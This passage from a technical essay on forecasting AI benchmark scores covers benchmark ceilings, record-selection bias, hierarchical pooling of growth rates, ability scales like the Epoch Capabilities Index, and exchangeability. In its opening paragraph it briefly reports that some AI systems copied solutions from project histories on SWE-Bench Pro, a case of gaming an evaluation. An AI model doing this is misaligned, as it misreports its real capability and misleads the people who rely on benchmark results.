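The share of faulty tasks can also be a poor guide to the ceiling. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a review of SWE-Bench Pro that found many tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that the best AI systems had already reached 80.3%, above the ceiling of about 70% that the share of faulty tasks might suggest. Some faulty tasks are evidently still solvable, and The Decoder adds that some AI systems had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

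Giving the ceiling a prior is therefore safer than fixing it. Benchmarks that have levelled off can inform that prior. Krakauer estimated ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for GPQA Diamond. The MMLU estimate is consistent with 6.5% of that benchmark's questions containing errors.

### The bias from keeping only records

Forecasters who keep only record scores select partly for luck. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains that because the maximum is a convex function, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected maximum of several noisy estimates is at least as large as the maximum of their expected values. If several AI systems are about equally good, the record usually goes to one that scored higher than it would on a fresh set of tasks.

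*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured this bias on 14 benchmarks. It estimated that the top score of 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, was 0.9 percentage points too high. Seven of the record's 13 rises in 2025 were smaller than that. The bias was largest on two benchmarks with only 50 tasks each, where it was 3.1 and 3.9 points.

The bias usually varies in log-odds from date to date, so it changes the fitted growth rate as well as raising the line. Suppose three equally good AI systems with independent errors compete for the record at each of the invented benchmark's three dates. If their true score is 2%, the best of the three will average about 3.2%, which is 0.5 too high in log-odds. If their true score is 10%, the best will average about 12.5%, which is only 0.25 too high. The early records are therefore more inflated than the late ones, and the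 fit underestimates the growth rate by about 0.3 a year. If the number of competitors grows over time, the fit can instead overestimate the growth rate. The real effect is probably smaller than in this example, because AI systems attempt the same tasks and their errors are correlated.

Xu and colleagues correct the bias by repeatedly drawing smaller samples of tasks and ranking the AI systems again on each. They measure how much the winner's score in a sample exceeds its score on the full benchmark, scale that excess to the benchmark's size and subtract it. To test this, they picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.4 to 0.7 points. It requires results for every task, which developers often don't publish.

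A simpler approach is to decide which AI systems to include before looking at their scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran one version of its analysis using only the main numbered releases from three companies. It ran three other versions, one with record scores and two with different kinds of daily series, and its conclusions held in all four. Using only numbered releases avoids choosing AI systems by score, but some selection may remain because Epoch AI's index takes each system's highest score across settings such as the amount of reasoning.

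### What one benchmark can borrow from another

Growth rates are natural to pool because a change of 1 in log-odds per year has the same meaning on every benchmark, and because many causes of growth, such as larger training runs and better training methods, affect many benchmarks at once. The rates still differ, for example between domains. They also depend on how a benchmark is built, since scores rise faster when all the tasks are about equally hard than when they range from easy to nearly impossible.

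The date of the midpoint is harder to infer from other benchmarks because it depends on how hard the designers made the tasks. They can delay it by years by leaving out easier tasks, and a forecaster could not detect that choice from other benchmarks' results.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates that the levels of nine agent benchmarks have a standard deviation of 2.45 on its latent scale, with an interval from 1.4 to 4.2. If we read that scale as log-odds, 2.45 is about 1.6 years of progress at a growth rate of 1.5 a year. A forecaster who borrowed the average level could easily be wrong by that much. By contrast, if the growth rate is 1.7, the invented benchmark's three scores alone fix its level to within about two months of progress. So each aⱼ should keep its wide prior, and the benchmark's own data should determine it.

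When those data are missing, a predictor of difficulty can partly replace them. One candidate is the time that skilled people need for the tasks. If hⱼ is the typical human completion time on benchmark j, the midpoint can follow a regression,

mⱼ = b₀ + b₁·log₂(hⱼ) + eⱼ, with eⱼ ~ N(0, ω²),

where b₁ is the delay for each doubling of task length and ω is the spread that length fails to explain. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that they complete half the time. In a reanalysis of its data, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds that under exponential growth this length doubles about every 4.3 months. By that estimate, a benchmark whose tasks take people four times as long should reach its midpoint almost nine months later.

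The prediction is rough because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI systems. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* points out that a few very hard tasks can pull the average success rate well below the rate on a typical task of the same length. Other features of a benchmark may be less useful. Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of tasks predicted saturation most consistently, while task format had no strong effect.

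### When the invented benchmark reaches 50%

Going from 10% to 50% is an increase of 2.2 in log-odds. The table shows how long this takes under each way of estimating the growth rate. The interval for complete pooling assumes that the common rate has a standard error of 0.2, which is another invented number.

| Method | Growth rate per year | Time from 10% to 50% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
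| Separate fit | 2.5 | 10.5 months | 5 months to about 10 years |
| Partial pooling | 1.7 | 15.5 months | 10 months to 3.4 years |
| Complete pooling | 1.5 | 17.6 months | 14 to 24 months |

The interval for complete pooling is narrow because it leaves out the possibility that this benchmark differs from the average. If the true spread of growth rates is 0.6, about half of all benchmarks have rates outside the range the interval covers.

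These figures start every line at the observed score of 10%. A full fit would re-estimate the level along with the growth rate. With a growth rate of 1.7, the line that best fits the three scores passes through about 8.8% at month 8 and takes another 16.5 months to reach 50%.

### A benchmark with no results

The growth-curve model can also make a forecast for a benchmark that no one has run yet. Its growth rate is simply another draw from the shared distribution, so the prediction has mean μ and variance

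τ² + SE(μ)²,

where SE(μ) is the standard error of the estimated mean. More benchmarks make the second term smaller but do nothing to the first. In the invented example, nine well-measured benchmarks would give SE(μ) = 0.6/√9 = 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.63 for the new growth rate. With 900 benchmarks, it would still be 0.60.

The 95% interval for the new growth rate therefore runs from about 0.3 to 2.7 a year. If the benchmark started at exactly 10%, it would most likely take about 17.6 months to reach 50%, with an interval from 10 months to more than eight years. Including the invented benchmark's three results lowers the upper end to 3.4 years and hardly changes the lower end.

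The starting level is also unknown. Even if the designers succeed in getting a launch score between 0.1% and 10%, that range spans 4.7 in log-odds, or about three years of growth at the average rate. A forecaster can narrow the range with human completion times, but one early test of a good AI system would probably help more.

The interval's reliability also depends on the set of benchmarks used to estimate it. According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is a growth rate of about 3.9 a year. A forecaster relying on the invented distribution would have considered that rate practically impossible.

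### Forecasting new products from old ones

Marketing researchers have used hierarchical growth curves for decades, because companies want sales forecasts for products that have barely gone on sale. Their standard growth curve is the Bass model. In one common form, the number of new buyers in a period is

[A + B·N/M]·[M − N],

where N is the number of people who have already bought the product and M is the number who eventually will. A measures outside influences such as advertising, and B measures the influence of earlier buyers. If A is close to zero, total sales follow nearly a logistic curve, with B as the growth rate and M as the ceiling. The teaching note *The Bass Model* says that fitting the three parameters to a single product takes at least four observations, one more than the invented benchmark has.

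Lenk and Rao's *New Models from Old* (1990) solved this problem by pooling sales data from dissimilar products. It used two stages of priors. The first, like the distribution with mean μ and spread τ, describes how the Bass parameters vary from product to product. The second, like the priors for μ and τ, expresses uncertainty about the first. Before a launch, the forecast is the average over the first distribution. As sales come in, the forecast adapts to the new product.

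Lenk and Rao report that the method gives useful early forecasts, while the alternatives either rely on a linear version of the Bass model that has known faults or give reasonable forecasts only after the sales curve has passed its turning point. They also show how to add predictors, which could be used the way human completion time is used for benchmarks.

Benchmarks are easier to forecast than products in one respect, because their ceilings are usually near 100%, whereas a product's eventual number of buyers could be almost anything. But a benchmark's starting point is harder to estimate, since it can be anywhere on the S-curve, while every product starts with no buyers.

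## Pooling through a common scale of ability

The growth-curve model uses an AI system's release date but not its results on other benchmarks. If an AI system has already taken twenty benchmarks, a forecaster knows roughly how capable it is, and even one score on a new benchmark gives some idea of how hard that benchmark is. Common-scale models use these results by placing AI systems and benchmarks on a single numerical scale. A prominent example is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks to compare AI systems over time.

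### One equation for every score

Common-scale models come from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who had taken different exams. In its original form it describes single questions. The index applies it to whole benchmarks, as if each were one question that an AI system can get partly right:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Here C is the AI system's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ turns log-odds back into a score, so for a score p the equation is the same as

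ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D).

An AI system whose ability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%, and each additional point of ability adds α to the log-odds of its expected score. Epoch AI compares C to a chess player's rating and D to a chess puzzle's rating.

The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Suppose success on each task follows the same equation with a slope of 1. If all the tasks are equally hard, the benchmark's slope is also 1. If their difficulties have a standard deviation of 3, the benchmark's average score follows a curve with a slope of about 0.47, because a gain in ability helps mainly with tasks near the AI system's current level.

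If the ability of the best AI system, or frontier ability, rises by v points a year, the log-odds of the best score on a benchmark with slope α grow by αv a year. Since v is the same for all benchmarks, their growth rates can differ only if their slopes do. A common-scale model therefore pools the pace of progress completely. This makes the estimate of the pace more precise, but if AI systems are improving faster at mathematics than at biology, the equation cannot represent the difference.

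Scores alone do not determine the scale. An ability of 2, a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 3 give log-odds of 3, but so do an ability of 7, a difficulty of 6 and a slope of 3, or an ability of 20, a difficulty of 10 and a slope of 0.3. Adding a constant to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing every slope by it. Statisticians call this an identification problem. The analyst solves it by choosing a zero point and a unit by convention. Ho and colleagues, whose 2025 paper is the basis of the index, did this by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

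### Thirty-eight benchmarks on one scale

Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. They left out systems with scores on three or fewer benchmarks to make sure the benchmarks overlapped. They used least squares with a small penalty on large parameter values. The penalty acts like a prior of fixed width, so the analyst chooses how strongly the estimates shrink instead of estimating this from the data.

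R², the share of the variation in actual scores that the predicted scores explain, averaged 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on those with more than 25. The second group includes the first, so benchmarks with 26 to 40 scores must have averaged less than 0.71. Both figures measure how well the curve fits, which is an easier test than forecasting, and neither covers sparse benchmarks.

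GPT-5's estimated ability at its high reasoning setting is 2.65, a number that means little by itself. Ho and colleagues made the scale more concrete by relating it to time horizons, a measure that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced for METR. An AI system's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do the tasks that the system completes with 50% probability.

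Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line relating ability to the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the AI systems for which they had both. On the remaining systems, the R² was 0.85. Replacing ability with the log-odds of the score on a single benchmark gave an R² of 0.75 for GPQA Diamond and a median of 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten AI systems, which makes a high value easy to get. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks helps, because the combined scale predicted time horizons, which were not used to build it, better than a typical single benchmark did. The fitted line implies that each additional unit of ability multiplies the time horizon by about 40.

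Ho and colleagues also tested a forecast made as if in September 2024, by extending a straight line through the abilities of the AI systems that had set records by then. The forecast slightly underestimated abilities over the following year, probably because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers chose a date just before these models appeared to make the test as hard as possible, so the small error is encouraging. But the forecast was for overall ability, which can stay on trend even when scores on a particular benchmark do not.

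Ho and colleagues suggest that forecasters could use the same line to predict scores on individual benchmarks, especially ones with few results. They add that if a benchmark depends on skills that a single number doesn't capture, extrapolating from that benchmark's own scores may work better.

### Epoch AI's priors

Epoch AI has since replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI systems. The table shows Epoch AI's priors on the scale used for fitting.

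| Quantity | Prior | Pooling across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, C | Uniform from −50 to 50 | Complete: each AI system has one ability for all benchmarks |
| Difficulty, D | Uniform from −50 to 50 | None |
| Slope, α | Lognormal with median 1 and estimated spread | Partial |
| Noise level, σ_b | Lognormal with estimated median and spread, cut off at 0.5 | Partial |

The uniform priors are so wide that they hardly influence the estimates. They span 100 units of ability, while the score on a benchmark with a slope of 1 rises from 20% to 80% over 2.8 units.

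The slope has a lognormal prior, so its logarithm has a normal distribution. The standard deviation of that distribution, τ_α, is the between-benchmark spread. Its own prior has a median of 0.5 and 95% of its probability between 0.19 and 1.33. If τ_α is 0.5, then 95% of benchmarks have slopes between 0.38 and 2.7 times the typical one. A benchmark's growth rate is its slope times the common pace, so τ_α is also the spread of the logarithms of the growth rates. In this respect the index works like the growth-curve model, with ability in place of time. The prior for τ_α gives no probability to a spread of exactly zero, so the slopes cannot all collapse to a single value the way the estimated effects did in the eight-schools example.

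The noise level describes how far scores on a benchmark scatter around its curve. If the expected score is μ, the standard deviation of the actual score is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ)),

which equals σ_b at a score of 50% and shrinks toward either end. The typical noise level has a prior with a median of 0.1, or 10 percentage points, and 95% of its probability between about 4 and 27 points. A noise level of 0.1 gives a score the precision of a 25-task benchmark, whatever its real number of tasks. Estimating the noise level from the scores has the advantage of including differences in prompts and tools. The disadvantage is that a sparse benchmark with 1,000 tasks gets little credit for its size, because three scores are too few to show that its noise is low.

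To identify the scale, the fit constrains the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to multiply to 1. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. These two abilities have no uncertainty by definition, and the interval for any other system describes its position relative to them. Epoch AI includes a system only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, where scores are most informative about ability.

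### When all the scores are near zero

Other benchmarks can therefore supply estimates of the abilities of the AI systems tested on a new benchmark, along with a plausible slope and noise level for it. The new benchmark's difficulty has to be estimated from its own scores, and scores near zero determine it poorly.

Suppose an AI system scores 1% on a new benchmark. The log-odds are −4.6, so α(C − D) must be about −4.6. The score fits a slope of 0.21 with a difficulty 22 points above the system's ability just as well as a slope of 0.08 with a difficulty 57 points above it.

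In principle, a second score can distinguish the two cases. If another AI system has 10 points more ability and scores 3%, its log-odds are 1.1 higher and the slope is about 0.11. But with a noise level of 0.1, the standard error of this slope is roughly 0.23, twice the estimate. The other benchmarks would therefore determine the estimated slope almost entirely, and the estimated difficulty would depend on that slope. Similar trade-offs occur throughout the index. Epoch AI reports that ability, difficulty and slope are so strongly correlated that its software's default method needs about 12,000 draws per chain to estimate them.

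Ho and colleagues warn that they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, and their warning applies to scores like these. Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty makes the forecast date too late, which is more dangerous than too early when the benchmark measures a harmful capability.

Epoch AI's clipping rule can also make a benchmark with a set of zero scores look easier than it is. Epoch AI describes scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce exactly 0% or 100%, so it first clips all scores to between 0.1% and 99.9%. With a noise level of 0.1, a clipped zero has the highest likelihood when the expected score is about 1.1%, and its likelihood is only a fifth as high when the expected score is 0.1%. In the growth-curve model, which uses the binomial distribution, a zero is fully consistent with an impossibly hard benchmark.

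The same problem can occur at the top of the scale. *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the choice of limit for perfect scores affects the index. Clipping them to 99.99% instead of 99.9% would raise their log-odds from 6.9 to 9.2. A forecaster who knows how many tasks each AI system solved can avoid clipping by combining the ability equation with the binomial or beta-binomial distribution.

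### From ability to a forecast

To forecast a sparse benchmark, the forecaster first estimates its slope and difficulty from the scores of a few AI systems whose abilities are already well known. The forecaster then projects frontier ability, usually along a straight line, and uses the equation to convert the projected ability at each date into a score.

The examples below project frontier ability forward at 15 index points a year. This pace is based on Ho and colleagues, who estimated that frontier ability rises by 0.55 of their units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. On their scale, GPT-5 at its high setting is between 0.68 and 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, depending on the Sonnet release. The two models are 20 points apart on the index, so one unit equals roughly 24 to 29 points and the pace is about 13 to 16 points a year. This conversion is approximate because Epoch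 AI now fits the index differently. The pace has also been higher since progress accelerated in 2024.

Epoch AI gives WeirdML (unusual machine learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. Raising a score from 20% to 80% adds 2.77 to the log-odds, which takes about 35 points of ability (about 2.3 years) on WeirdML and about 13 points (about 11 months) on ARC-AGI. The table shows the expected scores as frontier ability rises from 125.

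| Time from start | Frontier ability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 16% | 1% |
| 6 months | 132.5 | 26% | 6% |
| 1 year | 140 | 39% | 24% |
| 18 months | 147.5 | 54% | 61% |
| 2 years | 155 | 68% | 88% |

Both benchmarks reach 50% at the same time, about 16 months after the start. A forecaster who compared only the starting scores of 16% and 1% would probably have expected WeirdML to get there much earlier.

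For a sparse benchmark, the slope is uncertain. Suppose, for example, that slopes have a median of 0.13 and a τ_α of 0.5, and that the best current AI system scores 1%. The difficulty is then most likely about 35 points above frontier ability, with a 95% interval from 13 to 95. If frontier ability rises 15 points a year, the score reaches 50% after about 2.4 years, with an interval from 11 months to 6.3 years. Including the noise in the score and the uncertainty in the pace would widen this interval.

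The waiting time here is 4.6/(αv), the distance in log-odds divided by the growth rate, the same as in the growth-curve model. A common scale therefore adds little to pooled growth rates if a benchmark's only results are records by the best AI systems.

The common scale adds much more when the results come from AI systems other than the best one, as often happens with expensive benchmarks. Suppose the only AI system tested so far is 20 points below the best one on this scale and scores 10%. A forecaster who treated this score as the record would start much too low. The equation predicts that the best AI system would already score about 35% if the slope is 0.08, or 88% if the slope is 0.21. Because these predictions differ so much, a single run of the best AI system would reveal a lot about the slope.

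### Other common scales

Earlier work tied ability to the resources used in training. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto summarised the benchmark scores of about 100 publicly available AI systems with a few underlying abilities. They assumed that these abilities rise with the logarithm of training compute, at an efficiency that varies between families of AI systems. Later that year, Maia Polo and colleagues proposed the Sloth scaling laws, which also explain scores through a few shared skills. These skills depend on a system's size and amount of training data, again with a different efficiency for each family.

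These methods can forecast an AI system's capabilities before anyone trains it, if the forecaster knows its size and training data. Ho and colleagues assume no relationship between ability and compute, so their method also covers AI systems whose developers keep such details secret. But the forecaster then has to project ability over time without modeling what drives it.

METR's time horizon is also a common scale. Its equation has the same S-shape but uses the logarithm of human completion time instead of estimated difficulty. This lets METR place a new task on the scale before any AI system has tried it, as long as someone knows how long the task takes people. Those completion times are becoming harder to establish. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a set of results METR published in November, also reports that capabilities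 are getting harder to measure.

According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks with estimated completion times far longer than those in the original set. Any error in a task's estimated time shifts its position on the scale. AI systems did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A forecaster who placed a benchmark of research judgement on a scale built mainly from coding tasks would probably have overestimated the scores.

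Adding abilities to the model can reduce this kind of error. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* analyses single questions instead of whole benchmarks, using results from 100 AI systems on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. Without information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, it found two main dimensions, safety and general reasoning. Working with single questions also avoids a problem that Ho and colleagues point out in their own method, which gives the same questions twice as much weight if someone splits a benchmark into two similar halves. They still used whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

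A Bayesian extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates four abilities for each AI system, labelled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and the ability to answer older question sets. Each benchmark has four loadings, which determine how much each ability counts toward scores on that benchmark, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The extension also includes groups of humans as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts.

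The extension predicted left-out scores better than a version with a single ability, but it needed more assumptions. Only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and benchmarks had scores, and repeated runs of the fit at first arrived at different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the builders added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of AI systems is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently.

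This drawback is especially serious for sparse benchmarks. With four abilities, each benchmark has four loadings and a difficulty to estimate, and three scores can't determine five parameters. The forecast then depends mostly on the priors, and the forecaster has to decide whether the new benchmark resembles, for example, a science exam or an agentic task.

### Why benchmarks need AI systems in common

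Suppose one group of AI systems has taken only mathematics benchmarks and another has taken only biology benchmarks. We could add 50 points to every ability and difficulty on the biology side without changing any predicted score, so we can't tell from the scores which group is more capable. If one AI system takes benchmarks of both kinds, we can no longer shift one side alone, but a point of ability could still mean different things on the two sides. We need two shared AI systems of clearly different ability to fix both the position of the scale and the size of a point.

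Partial pooling cannot replace these links. If slopes are similar in both fields, pooling them makes the size of a point roughly comparable, but with flat priors on ability and difficulty, the relative position of the two groups remains unknown. *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, an October 2026 study of leaderboards for AI agents, makes the general point that hierarchical priors can produce estimates for comparisons with little support in the data, but cannot provide evidence about how disconnected parts of a leaderboard relate.

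The study's main leaderboard has nine benchmarks and 54 language models, counting each reasoning setting separately. Nine of these language models appear on every benchmark, so they link the benchmarks well. But an agent also needs a scaffold, the software that gives a language model tools and turns its output into actions. The leaderboard includes 13 scaffolds, and six of the nine benchmarks have results from only two of them.

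Scaffolds can change how language models rank. The study measured how reliably each benchmark ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed combinations of language model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the language models themselves. A language model that used one scaffold on an old benchmark and another on a new one therefore links the two benchmarks less reliably than if it had used the same scaffold on both. This problem also affects the data behind the index, since Ho and colleagues note that the scores they collected from outside sources generally come from varying scaffolds.

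Links also weaken as benchmarks age. In the index with four abilities, the eight benchmarks most closely tied to the older question sets had no results for any AI system released after mid-2024. The estimates of recent systems' abilities on those question sets therefore came from the priors, and the builders left these estimates out of their forecasts. Someone launching an expensive benchmark can prevent such gaps by testing a few systems that already have results on many other benchmarks, keeping the scaffold the same where possible. These systems should differ in ability, but the weaker ones help little if they all score zero.

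### Does ability have a unit?

Ability has no natural unit, so, as critics often object, a pace of 15 points a year has no fixed meaning. In one sense this is harmless, because if we double every ability and difficulty, the pace doubles and the slopes halve, leaving the growth rate αv and every forecast score unchanged.

The objection is more serious for uneven stretching. The equation assumes that every benchmark's curve is logistic, so going from 27% to 50% requires the same increase in ability as going from 50% to 73%. Someone could stretch the upper part of the ability scale, change the shape of the curves to match, and fit all the past scores equally well. Without an assumption about the curves, scores can at best rank AI systems and cannot measure the distances between them.

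Stretching the scale can change a forecast made from the same history, because a trend that is straight on one scale may be curved on another. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a rise of 0.55 units of ability in a year multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6. Suppose the time horizon rose from 1 hour to 7.6 hours over the past year. A straight-line forecast of ability puts it at 58 hours after another year. A straight-line forecast of the hours themselves puts it at 14, which corresponds to a rise in ability of only 0.17 units.

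Past data can help to choose the scale. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier ability rose in a roughly straight line over several years, even though they estimated it without using dates. The time horizon in hours curved sharply upward over the same years, so a straight line in hours would have fit poorly. The past trend does not guarantee that ability will keep rising steadily, but the separate fit makes a similar assumption, that scores follow a straight line in log-odds. The forecast itself is a score on a particular benchmark at a particular date, so its unit is clear.

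Time horizons have a natural unit, human time, but equal ratios of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also gave better predictions in cross-validation. A forecaster who uses human completion time to predict a new benchmark's difficulty should fit a curve instead of assuming that every doubling of task length adds the same delay.

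## Deciding which benchmarks may be pooled

The growth-curve model draws growth rates from a distribution shared by all the benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index does the same with slopes. Before fitting either, the forecaster has to decide which benchmarks to pool. Results from a mathematics exam might improve the forecast for a new coding benchmark, while results from a driving test might distort it. Statisticians call the condition for pooling exchangeability.

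### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Growth rates are exchangeable if the forecaster's joint probability distribution for them stays the same when we shuffle the benchmarks' names. For example, a growth rate of 1 for benchmark A and 3 for benchmark B must be as plausible as the reverse. Exchangeability is a judgement about what the forecaster knows before seeing the scores. Independent draws from one known distribution are a special case, as *Hierarchical Models* notes, but exchangeable quantities need not be independent. Pooling relies on dependence between the growth rates. If the forecaster doesn't know the average growth rate, learning that A's scores rise quickly is a reason to expect B's to rise quickly too.

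The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that connects exchangeability to hierarchical models. McGill University's *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* (2023) gives it for an infinite sequence of quantities that each equal 0 or 1. If the sequence is exchangeable, there is a distribution π such that any particular run of n results containing s ones has probability

∫ q^s · (1 − q)^(n − s) · π(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

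Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, describes this as a mixture of independent coin-tossing experiments. The results behave as if someone had picked a coin with an unknown bias q and tossed it repeatedly. Extensions of the theorem cover other quantities, so exchangeable growth rates behave like independent draws from a common but unknown distribution. The hierarchical model assumes that this distribution is normal, which exchangeability does not imply, and puts priors on its mean μ and spread τ.

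De Finetti's theorem can fail for short sequences. Suppose we draw both balls from an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. The two draws are exchangeable, but they always differ, whereas two tosses of a coin picked at random differ at most half the time, whatever the coin's bias. Diaconis (1977), in *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability*, shows that the theorem holds approximately for a finite sequence that is part of a much longer exchangeable one. The failure is therefore rarely a problem for benchmarks, because a forecaster can usually imagine many more of the same kind.

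### Exchangeable benchmarks can differ widely

Exchangeability does not require the benchmarks to be similar. Suppose half of them have a growth rate of 0.5 and half a rate of 4, but the forecaster has no idea which are which. They are exchangeable, and the statistical model will simply estimate a large spread of about 1.75. The invented benchmark would then keep 68% of its distance from the group mean, compared with 20% when the spread is 0.6. (A normal distribution would describe two such clusters poorly, but that is a problem with its shape.)

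Two benchmarks with nearly equal growth rates can also be non-exchangeable if the forecaster knows in advance which one rises faster. *BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6* uses the example of divorce rates in US states. Without the states' names, nothing distinguishes one rate from another. Someone who learns which state is Nevada, which long had unusually lenient divorce laws, should expect a higher rate there and can no longer treat the states as exchangeable.

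The forecaster should choose the benchmarks before looking at their growth rates. Removing a benchmark because its scores rose unusually fast makes benchmarks look more alike than they are. If growth rates have a spread of 0.6 and the forecaster discards every one more than 0.6 from the mean, the spread of the rest is only 0.32. The forecaster would then shrink the estimate for the next sparse benchmark much too far toward the mean.

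Forecasters usually do know something relevant about each benchmark, such as its domain, its task format or how long its tasks take people. They can still pool if the benchmarks are exchangeable given that information, which is called conditional exchangeability. For a predictor x, the growth rates become

kⱼ = β₀ + β₁xⱼ + eⱼ,

and only the leftover differences eⱼ have to be exchangeable. A forecaster who expects coding benchmarks to rise faster than driving tests can include domain as a predictor, and then needs only to have no further reason to expect one coding benchmark to outpace another.

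### Do scores on different benchmarks rise together?

AI systems that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI systems and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

These correlations support a common scale of ability, but they provide little evidence about whether growth rates are similar. If two benchmarks rank AI systems identically, their rank correlation is 1 even if the log-odds on one rise ten times as fast as on the other. Epoch AI also points out that a wide range of release dates inflates the correlations. Almost any benchmark will rank GPT-2 below an AI system released six years later.

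Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tried to separate ability from release date. Zhu used a leaderboard that tests every AI system in the same way. It had complete results on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each an AI system at one reasoning setting. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which explains correlations by a few underlying abilities, or factors. With three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share. Release date explained about half of the variation in that factor.

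Zhu then subtracted a straight-line trend in release date from each benchmark's scores and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33. The drop was larger, at 24 points, when Zhu kept only one configuration of each AI system. Even so, most of the shared variance remained, so the benchmarks share more than a tendency for scores to rise over time.

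Zhu also tested whether the other benchmarks could predict scores on a benchmark left out of the factor analysis. The targets were four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work or multi-step tasks with tools. A configuration's average score on the remaining 11 benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in the target, and three factors explained 81%. Release date and information about scale explained only 46%, which is a good reason to use an AI system's other results as well as its date.

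Whether three factors helped depended on the prediction method. With ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, they reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. A second linear method gave almost the same result. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, three factors increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18 respectively. Those methods predicted worse than ridge regression even with a single average, so the linear result deserves more weight. But the gain is small, and Zhu had dozens of configurations for learning how each factor relates to the target, far more than would be available for a sparse benchmark.

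Hardy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from answers to individual questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They compared six possible structures for the abilities behind the answers, including a separate, unrelated ability for each of the six benchmarks and a single ability for all of them. Instead of either, they chose a bifactor structure, which has one general ability and an additional ability specific to each benchmark. Its misfit on a standard measure was 0.05, compared with 0.06 for the single ability and 0.09 for the unrelated abilities.

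Hardy and colleagues also estimated how these abilities change with an AI system's size. A tenfold increase in parameters raised general ability by about 1.05 units. The abilities specific to five of the benchmarks changed by between −0.08 and 0.13, while the ability specific to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.52. Gains from size are therefore mostly shared across benchmarks, but scores on a benchmark that depends heavily on knowledge can rise considerably more than the rest. Their data cover only openly available AI systems, and size is only one cause of progress over time.

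The links between benchmarks may also weaken as training methods change. Krakauer found that a single component explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks for eight AI systems released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for four systems released after reasoning models appeared. The later group is too small to establish a decline.

The reason scores rise together also matters. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that one component captured about half the variance in the data behind Epoch's index. A second, borderline component favoured agentic tasks over vision and mathematics, and Anthropic's Claude systems scored highest on it. The article gives two possible explanations for the dominant component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability improves performance on everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers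 work on all of them because customers want them.

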